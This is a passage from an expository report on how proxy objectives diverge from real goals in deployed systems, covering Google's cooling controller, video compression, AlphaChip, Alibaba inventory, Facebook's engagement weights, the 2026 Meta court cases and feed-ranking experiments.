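The building controller grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind announced that a system that recommended settings had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Some of its neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Others predicted temperature and pressure, to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

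PUE is known to be an imperfect proxy because it can improve while total power consumption rises. In an invented example, computing equipment uses 10 megawatts and everything else uses 2, for a PUE of 1.20. Warmer air cuts the non-computing load to 1.8 megawatts, but the servers' internal fans speed up and raise the computing load to 10.5. PUE improves to 1.17, although total consumption rises from 12 megawatts to 12.3. Google has not reported such a case, and temperature limits would make it less likely.

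By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. The system rejects settings when it has low confidence in them. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again. Software monitors for violations, maintains constant communication between the cloud and the plant, switches to a neutral state if a limit is broken, and smooths that transition. The site's older rules remain as a backup, and operators can override the system at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Savings averaged about 30%, up from 12% at launch, but these figures are relative to the plants' historical efficiency, which is a weaker comparison than alternating control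 methods from day to day.

All the published cases in which the system surprised its operators were favourable. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), operators at a Midwestern site found its settings counterintuitive during a tornado watch, but concluded on closer inspection that they saved energy in those conditions. Operators cannot immediately tell whether an unfamiliar setting is a discovery or a fault, which is a good reason for limits that do not depend on their judgement in the moment.

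Public sources do not establish whether this controller used RL. Google's two accounts do not use the term, but both describe a system that chooses settings by using networks to predict their effects. Luo and colleagues call their own RL algorithm "similar" to the data-centre one, while Rawat declines to count the data-centre system as a confirmed RL deployment. The system provides better evidence about safeguards than about learned rewards.

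### Compressing video without a fixed penalty

When a video service compresses a clip, software has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame without exceeding a budget of bits. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero, an RL algorithm known for mastering chess and Go, to make these choices for a widely used video format. An obvious reward is

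quality − λ × (bitrate − target)

where λ is a fixed price for bits. The trouble is that extra bits are worth more in some videos than in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going 10% over budget improves a sports clip by 1.0 decibel, the unit of the quality measure, and a clip of someone talking by 0.2. To stop the policy from overspending on the sports clip, those extra bits must cost at least 1.0. But if they cost more than 0.2, the policy gains by leaving part of the budget unused on the other clip. No single λ works for both.

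Mandhane and colleagues tried this kind of penalty but found that it was hard to tune and gave poor results for both quality and the bit budget. They instead compared each attempt with a moving average of the policy's earlier attempts at the same video and budget.

| Earlier average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget | Within budget | +1 if quality is higher, −1 if lower |
| Within budget | Over budget | −1 |
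| Over budget | Within budget, or over by less | +1 |
| Over budget | Over by more | −1 |

The policy first learns to stay within the budget and then to improve quality. No one has to choose how many decibels to deduct for exceeding the budget. The average rises as the policy improves, so the policy must keep improving to beat it. The drawback is that the system must compress every training video several times at each budget for a fair comparison.

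On 3,062 five-second test clips, each compressed at nine budgets, the standard software exceeded the budget in 64% of cases and the learned policy in about 20%. The standard software overshot by more than 5% in 6.1% of cases and the learned policy in 2.0%. The comparison did not include live traffic or a policy trained on the fixed penalty.

Most of the learned policy's improvement on PSNR, the quality measure in its reward, did not carry over to VMAF, which is designed to reflect how people perceive video. PSNR is based on the average squared error between the original and compressed pixels. The policy's files were 4.7% smaller than the standard software's at equal PSNR, but only 0.5% smaller at equal VMAF. A second version was also rewarded for saving bits, at a fixed rate of exchange with quality. It raised the two savings to 6.3% and 1.9%, but landed within 5% of the target less often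 (70% of cases, against 84%). Rewarding PSNR is a mild case of a wrong concept, and the problem is visible only because the researchers reported both measures.

### The dispute over chip layout

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that RL could arrange a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, at least as well as human experts in under six hours. The system, which Google now calls AlphaChip, places the blocks one at a time and receives its reward at the end, based on a proxy cost calculated from estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Measuring the real outcome requires commercial tools to place the remaining components, route all the wires and check the timing, which would take too long after every training attempt.

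*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised to cover developments up to November 2025) reports the results of running that full process on layouts from several methods. The results below are for a four-core processor design, and lower is better in every column. The timing shortfall is the total amount of time by which signals arrive late.

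| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing (a classical search method) | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

In one of the more extreme of nine test cases, the layout with the best proxy cost had the worst timing, and the layout with the worst proxy cost had the best timing. Human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs.

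Cheng and colleagues also took 30 of AlphaChip's layouts for a smaller design, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and compared their rankings. The rank correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. The correlations with the two timing measures were below 0.1, so proxy cost was almost useless for predicting timing. Correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range, and the proxy may still separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But training pushes the system into this low-cost range, where it has to choose among decent layouts.

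According to Cheng and colleagues, Google's researchers objected that the tests in an earlier version of the assessment had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, relied on older manufacturing technologies and might have stopped before training converged. For the update, Cheng's team used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended number of training iterations and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Their conclusions did not change. Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases, although AlphaChip had better total timing in six.

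The dispute is partly unresolved because outsiders cannot check how well the proxy works on the Google AI chips used to develop AlphaChip. They have shown that it is unreliable on public designs, but by November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code needed to reproduce the 2021 results. In chip layout, a poor proxy is more likely to waste engineering time than to produce a faulty chip, because engineers check routing and timing before manufacture.

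Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, provide newer evidence that the reward is the weak point in this field. The team, from Nanjing University and Huawei, trained a reward model on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single chip design. They then used it to train the same kind of policy network as an existing system that was rewarded for short wires. On a set of public designs, the better of their two reward models reduced wire length by 5.4% and congestion by more than 70% on average. Because the policy network was the same, the comparison suggests that the reward caused the improvement. Learned rewards also have faults. The team's other model recognised the experts' choices better on the training designs, but it overfitted and was less accurate on an unfamiliar one.

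### Empty shelves against idle stock at Alibaba

Retailers have to balance running out of a product against paying to store too much of it. The textbook formula assigns a cost of b to each lost sale and h to each unit left over at the end of the day. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alibaba did not use this formula for Tmall because the company found b and h hard to quantify, and because retailers cannot observe how many more customers would have bought a product after it sold out.

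Alibaba's learner instead minimises a weighted sum of two measures. The *stockout rate* is the percentage of days that end with no stock left, and the *turnover time* is average stock divided by average daily sales. In one published test, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counted as much as cutting turnover time by about two days. Of two hypothetical policies, one with 6% stockouts and 27 days of stock would score 6 + 27/2 = 19.5, which is better than the 20 scored by one with 5% and 30 days. As with LinkedIn's notifications, a different weight could reverse the ranking. In the deployed system, the weights depend on business goals that staff set, since availability matters more for bestsellers than for products that rarely sell.

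The stockout rate is easier to observe than lost sales, but it counts a day on which one customer leaves empty-handed the same as a day on which 200 do. A policy that loses 200 sales on one day has a lower stockout rate than one that loses a single sale on each of two days. Xie and colleagues do not report lost sales, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

An offline inventory test shows how to distinguish a bad reward from bad learning. One learner output order quantities directly. Another learned a target stock level, from which the system subtracted stock on hand or on its way. This second learner also scaled its orders to past and forecast demand. Both had the same objective and data, but the first learner's stockout rate was 10.1 percentage points higher and its turnover time was 6.1 days longer. Because it did worse on both terms of the objective, no choice of weights could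 explain the gap.

The pilot in July 2024 covered 10% of Tmall's imported products and reduced stockouts by 0.83 points and turnover time by 9.5 days, relative to the other 90%. Alibaba had picked products with obvious problems, some of which might have improved anyway. After a much wider launch in April 2025, Alibaba estimated that the learner had shortened turnover time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones compared with the old system, with no clear change in stockouts. By October 2025 the learner was managing more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

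### Why so few failures are on record

None of these accounts describes a reward fault that seriously harmed a live system. One reason, as with most deployed RL, is that the learners control little. In the buildings, a hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, and the learner could set the chilled water temperature only between 40 and 52°F. Constraints also rule out the most obvious ways to save energy by causing other harm, but only harm that someone has thought to list and can measure. For example, a limit on how often chillers switch on and off prevents a kind of wear that the energy reward does not measure.

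The aims are also easier to measure than a viewer's satisfaction, though this advantage is limited because PSNR, stockout days and the chip proxy are all proxies for other goals. Slow harms could also escape notice. The building controller predicted effects only 15 minutes ahead, and a three-month trial is too short to reveal much about wear on machinery.

Selective publication probably also explains some of the silence about reward misspecification. Xie and colleagues acknowledge leaving out many details for confidentiality. Google, however, released enough of AlphaChip's code for outsiders to run the system, and AlphaChip is also the case where problems with the proxy are best documented.

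## Internal documents and court records on engagement ranking

Companies rarely publish what their staff think of a ranking objective once it is live, so most public knowledge comes from files employees leaked and exhibits lawyers obtained for trial. The fullest record concerns Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed. People set that ranker's weights by hand, so this is a comparison case rather than an RL failure. It still shows how a company responded when its researchers reported that a proxy was not working as intended.

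### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that start conversations between people. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts users might want to interact with and rank those posts higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave well-being as the reason. He cited research showing that passive watching was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

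Facebook called the new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, give the points that each interaction earned:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

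Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the points to measure success and arranged the feed to produce as many as possible. In effect, the ranker multiplied hand-set weights by predicted probabilities, as Facebook's early notification system did.

Here is how two posts would compare if they drew the following (invented) responses, leaving out the multipliers:

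| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 120 | 10 hearts | 5 | 120 + 50 + 150 = 320 |
| Political insult | 20 | 20 angry faces | 20 | 20 + 100 + 600 = 720 |

The insulting post scores much higher. Giving the angry face no points would lower its total only to 620, because most of its points come from comments, and a significant comment earns 30 points whether its writer is grateful or furious.

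### What Facebook's researchers found

The change worked by the company's business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed. In tests in August 2018, the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users also got more meaning from posts shared by close connections, and those posts were more trustworthy.

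In a survey by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. He cited a post about things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 points in Facebook's ranking system. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

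Political parties described the same pressure. According to an April 2019 internal report by two Facebook researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

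Publishers and campaign staff learned to exploit the formula by trying different posts, watching which ones spread and making more of those, roughly as a bandit algorithm does. A test that changes the ranking for a small share of users would tend to miss this behavior, because publishers and campaigns have little reason to change what they write until the new ranking reaches most of their audience.

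These reports are good evidence of how parties and publishers responded, but weaker evidence of how much angrier posts on Facebook became. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside analysis that found a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Spanish pages about social and political issues. The rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could have caused much of it. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

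### Which weights Facebook cut

Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, and the company adopted some of them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff propose a lower weight for emoji reactions, but Facebook drops the plan at the last moment |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces "downstream MSI" for civic and health posts |
| 2020 | Facebook cuts an emoji reaction from 5 likes to 1.5 |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |
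| By October 2021 | The angry reaction counts for nothing |

*Downstream MSI* raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. These tests are the strongest causal evidence in the leaked record because staff changed the suspected part of the formula itself.

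The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that from 2017 Facebook valued each emoji reaction at five likes. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and they did not know that this would bring them more such posts. For those users, the weight should have been negative. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research that linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxicity, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users saw less misinformation after Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

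Critics thought the headlines about anger were unfair. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Techdirt's critique of the Post's article, suggests a headline saying that Facebook weighted all the new emojis heavily, "leading to unintended consequences". Both are right that Facebook did not single out anger, but total use does not show which posts benefited. If hearts are spread over millions of family photos and angry faces are concentrated on a few thousand political posts, the rarer emoji can still determine which posts reach the top of a political feed.

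Penalties applied outside the formula did not reliably make up for a bad weight. Facebook could demote posts it suspected of being harmful, but Nieman Lab reports that these demotions sometimes failed. The wide range of scores helps explain why. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more. Halving a billion-point score would still leave the post far ahead of almost all others.

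Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that any optimisation would be exploited in some ways and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said in a news report reposted by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept updating the formula, but that the goal of encouraging interaction between family and friends had not changed.

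### Accident or intention?

One reading is that Facebook made an honest mistake. It wanted people to have better interactions and used comments and reshares to measure them, but the change led to arguments. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to foresee how the change might backfire. Zuckerberg's forecast that people would spend less time on Facebook also fits this reading, since a company interested only in holding attention would probably not choose a change it expected to have that effect.

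Internal documents also support a less generous reading. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that likes, comments and reshares were falling in late 2017, and that Facebook quickly drew up the MSI plan that December. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. If the aim was to reverse the decline in engagement, the ranker largely did what its owners wanted but harmed everybody else. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, that would be a failure of social alignment but not of direct alignment.

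Facebook's motives at launch were probably mixed, but the record of what happened later is clearer. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal to extend the downstream MSI change beyond civic and health posts and beyond a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. She wrote in a memo afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging a repair to MSI by its effect on MSI. Its leaders had heard the warnings by then, so they kept the downstream MSI term for other posts deliberately, even if adopting it had been a mistake.

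That conclusion relies heavily on one employee's summary of a meeting, and nobody has published what "material" meant. The wider record is also partial, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, chose which documents to copy. Gizmodo, which published some of them, describes the view they give as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many of the people who wrote them worked on integrity teams, whose job was to find harm, while colleagues who were satisfied with MSI had less reason to write memos about it.

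### The verdicts of March 2026

Trials made more internal documents public. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It awarded a young woman $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%.

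Neither verdict is a finding about a ranking objective. The New Mexico sum is the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the state had accused Meta of making false public statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated child sexual exploitation. A company could break or obey that law regardless of how well its reward was specified. The Los Angeles verdict concerned design more directly, but a jury can find a product negligently designed because of autoplay or endless scrolling, which are fixed features that involve no learned policy.

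California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury awarded them, so it concluded that the companies' conduct was worse than careless. The award doesn't mean that anyone wanted users to come to harm, or that the jury traced the harm to a particular metric.

A second phase of the New Mexico case, before Judge Bryan Biedscheid without a jury, produced more detail about what Meta knew. PPC Land (2026) describes several of the exhibits and some of the testimony:

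| Evidence | Content |
|---|---|
| Internal test, June 2019 | 26% of the people recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| Presentation, May 2020 | Approval is a huge reward for teenagers; fewer notifications mean fewer sessions and less time spent |
| Internal chat, October 2020 | The "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors |
| Presentation, August 2022 | 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
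| Expert testimony | Staff regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "dark patterns" |

Only the May 2020 presentation directly addresses time spent as an outcome. It shows that staff understood how notifications, visits and viewing time were connected, the same chain that LinkedIn's engineers wrote into a reward. It does not establish that Meta trained a notification policy to maximise teenagers' viewing time. The two exhibits about contact between adults and minors describe a recommender with a dangerous side effect but do not identify what it was optimising.

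Biedscheid ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He based the size of the harm on an estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. That figure covers social media as a whole, and he reduced the award to reflect Meta's share of the market. The estimate compares exposure with no exposure, so it cannot show how much of the harm would remain if the same apps ranked posts differently. Randomised experiments that vary the feed are better suited to that question.

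Meta's expert criticised the estimate, but Judge Biedscheid found that the expert's own presentation of the data was incomplete. Meta also argued that the claim was barred by Section 230, a federal law that broadly protects platforms from liability for what users post. Biedscheid disagreed, because the state was suing over the design of the platforms. Meta has said it will appeal.

In June, the judge refused to set aside the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reports in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeals appear to be still pending in December 2026. A second trial in Los Angeles ended during jury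 selection. Meta settled on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled three days later. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) notes that TikTok and YouTube's owner, Alphabet, had also settled. The settlements avoided a full trial, which could have produced another verdict and made more internal documents public.

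### Remedies that leave the ranking alone

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, but declined to order changes to its algorithms. He accepted that the platforms did harm, but called New Mexico's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and the state had not given him a replacement objective that he could enforce. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* quotes his further concern that such an order would "directly alter and limit" how platforms display content, which raised problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Courts may disagree on this, as a federal judge in California had found a day earlier that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech.

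Instead, he imposed limits outside the ranking system. Meta must stop most notifications to minors in New Mexico at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and cap their use of Facebook and Instagram at a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

Meta agreed in August to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion in a settlement, while denying the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A federal judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, though a parent can lift both. Users under 18 can also choose a feed that is not personalised (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*). The settlement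 does not address infinite scroll or end lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

A time limit works like the constraints in the cooling plants. Suppose one ranking would keep a teenager on Instagram for three hours a day and another for two. Under a two-hour daily limit, both yield two hours, so Meta gains no extra time from the first ranking. But a ranker that maximises comments will still fill those hours with the posts that draw the most comments. The limit therefore doesn't address the complaint about MSI, which was about what people saw rather than how long they used the product.

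Biedscheid worried that restricting features such as autoplay only at Meta could threaten the company's viability, and said that legislatures and government agencies should set rules for a whole industry. The settlement addresses this competitive problem by tying some terms to what Meta's rivals do. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations, the default limit for teenagers on Meta's apps drops to one hour and Meta pays roughly $5 billion more. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

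PPC Land reports that on 10 July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through addictive design. The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender systems, and Meta could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. A finding that a recommender is addictive does not establish which objective made it so or what it should maximise instead.

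## Outside audits and field experiments on engagement ranking

The leaked memos show what Facebook's staff believed about their ranker. Researchers outside the ranking teams have tested similar beliefs on real users, often by randomly changing what people see. None of their studies isolates the effect of RL, so they are comparison cases, like Facebook's points system.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

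An engagement ranker treats a reply or a long pause over a post as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for a preference inferred from behaviour and *stated preference* for one that people report when asked. The two can differ, since someone may reply to an insult but wish they had never seen it.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranked timeline on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. This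 comparison separates the ranker's influence from the user's own choice of accounts.

The table gives the ranked timeline's average difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations. Participants answered the questions about parties only for political tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
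| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would mean that a random ranked tweet scored higher than a random chronological one about 57% of the time. A difference of 0.75 would mean about 70%.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Users slightly preferred the ranked timeline's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. This is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference, though the gap is modest and concentrated in politics.

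Ranking by stated preference has its own problems. Milli and colleagues scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan. Partisanship fell mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common.

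A reward based on these answers would therefore suit a company that wants satisfied users better than one that wants users to hear opposing views. Tweets could receive only three scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so its results might differ.

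The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to rate tweets they might normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues measured reactions immediately, so the audit can't show whether participants' feelings about the other party lasted.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing users' feeds affects their attitudes outside the feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed an extension that intercepted and rearranged their ranked feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made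 up about 11% of the average feed.

After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added extra flagged posts for another. Each group had its own control group. A week later, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to flagged posts | Warmth towards the opposing party (95% confidence interval) |
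|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Flagged posts added | +23% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term change in partisan hostility in the United States. Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny, but opposite changes to the feed moved attitudes in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Depending on the change, people also reported less or more anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

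Together, the Twitter audit and the experiment suggest that engagement ranking selects more hostile posts and that these posts make readers colder towards their opponents. It is less clear why the ranking selects them. In the experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than milder political ones. A ranker could therefore show readers more hostile posts simply by promoting political ones.

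The researchers found no significant change in visits, time spent, reshares or likes, but this is weak evidence that a platform could make the change without losing engagement. The reshare rate was 1.07% when hostile posts were added and 0.52% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to distinguish even that difference from chance. YouTube's engineers, by contrast, could detect a change of less than half a percent in satisfaction.

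*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or one of five alternative rankers, which changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months during the 2024 election campaign. They conclude that such rankers can reduce polarisation without necessarily hurting a business that depends on engagement. But participants reported more negative experiences on social media, and the rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

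The researchers in these experiments altered feeds that companies had already ranked, but a team led by William Brady at Northwestern University wrote its own rankers for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply them. The peer review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a plan to recruit 1,600 people and assign each to a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed or a more varied one. The varied feed would take at least a quarter of its posts from the user's political opponents and would demote toxic posts and posts from people who post very often.

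According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the engagement-ranked feed amplified moral, emotional and in-group content. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the varied feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Effects on behavior were modest over the two-month experiment.

The team designed the rankers, so it knew what each one favoured, but this made the setting less natural. Before the study began, referees objected that participants would use anonymous accounts on an unfamiliar network without their friends, and that the team's engagement ranker might not resemble a commercial one. One referee also warned that the sample could reliably detect only effects of 0.10 standard deviations or more. A 2021 experiment with 17,635 people had found effects on polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06.

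### Turning the ranker off, and on

The best-known experiments on feed ranking took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to give some users chronological feeds for three months. Princeton University (2023) reports that the samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and that Meta could not censor the findings. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not change detectably.

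A chronological feed is a useful baseline but not necessarily a better product, because it removes the ranker's bias toward engaging posts and also any filtering of unreliable ones.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These "break-glass" measures changed the control group's feed during the experiment, and the published study did not report this. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

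Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures may explain part of this difference. If the chronological share is set to 100, the ranked share is 59.1. If the measures had cut the ranked share by 24% throughout the experiment without affecting the chronological feed, the ranked share would normally have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78. That is 22% below the chronological share, instead of 41%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their periods do not match exactly.

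The measures could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranker. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that general caveat doesn't tell readers that this particular ranker had changed. Two of the study's authors, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, later joined the dispute. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that the omission raises basic questions about the data, and that academics who depend on a company's data and classifications cannot offer full transparency.

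A later experiment on X, run without the company's help, suggests another reason why turning a ranker off might change little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranker on as well as off.

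| Outcome | Ranker turned on | Ranker turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

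Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users follow while the ranker is on. The ranker shows them posts from conservative activists, and some users follow those activists and keep following them after it is turned off. An experiment that only turns the ranker off could therefore miss an effect it has already had. The group that had it turned off was about three times as large as the other group, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. But users who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, and the experiment did not randomise that earlier choice.

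The shift in opinions cannot be attributed to the reward either. The experiment switched X's whole ranking system on or off, so it cannot show whether predicted engagement or some other part of the system favoured conservative posts.

### What changes to individual feeds cannot show

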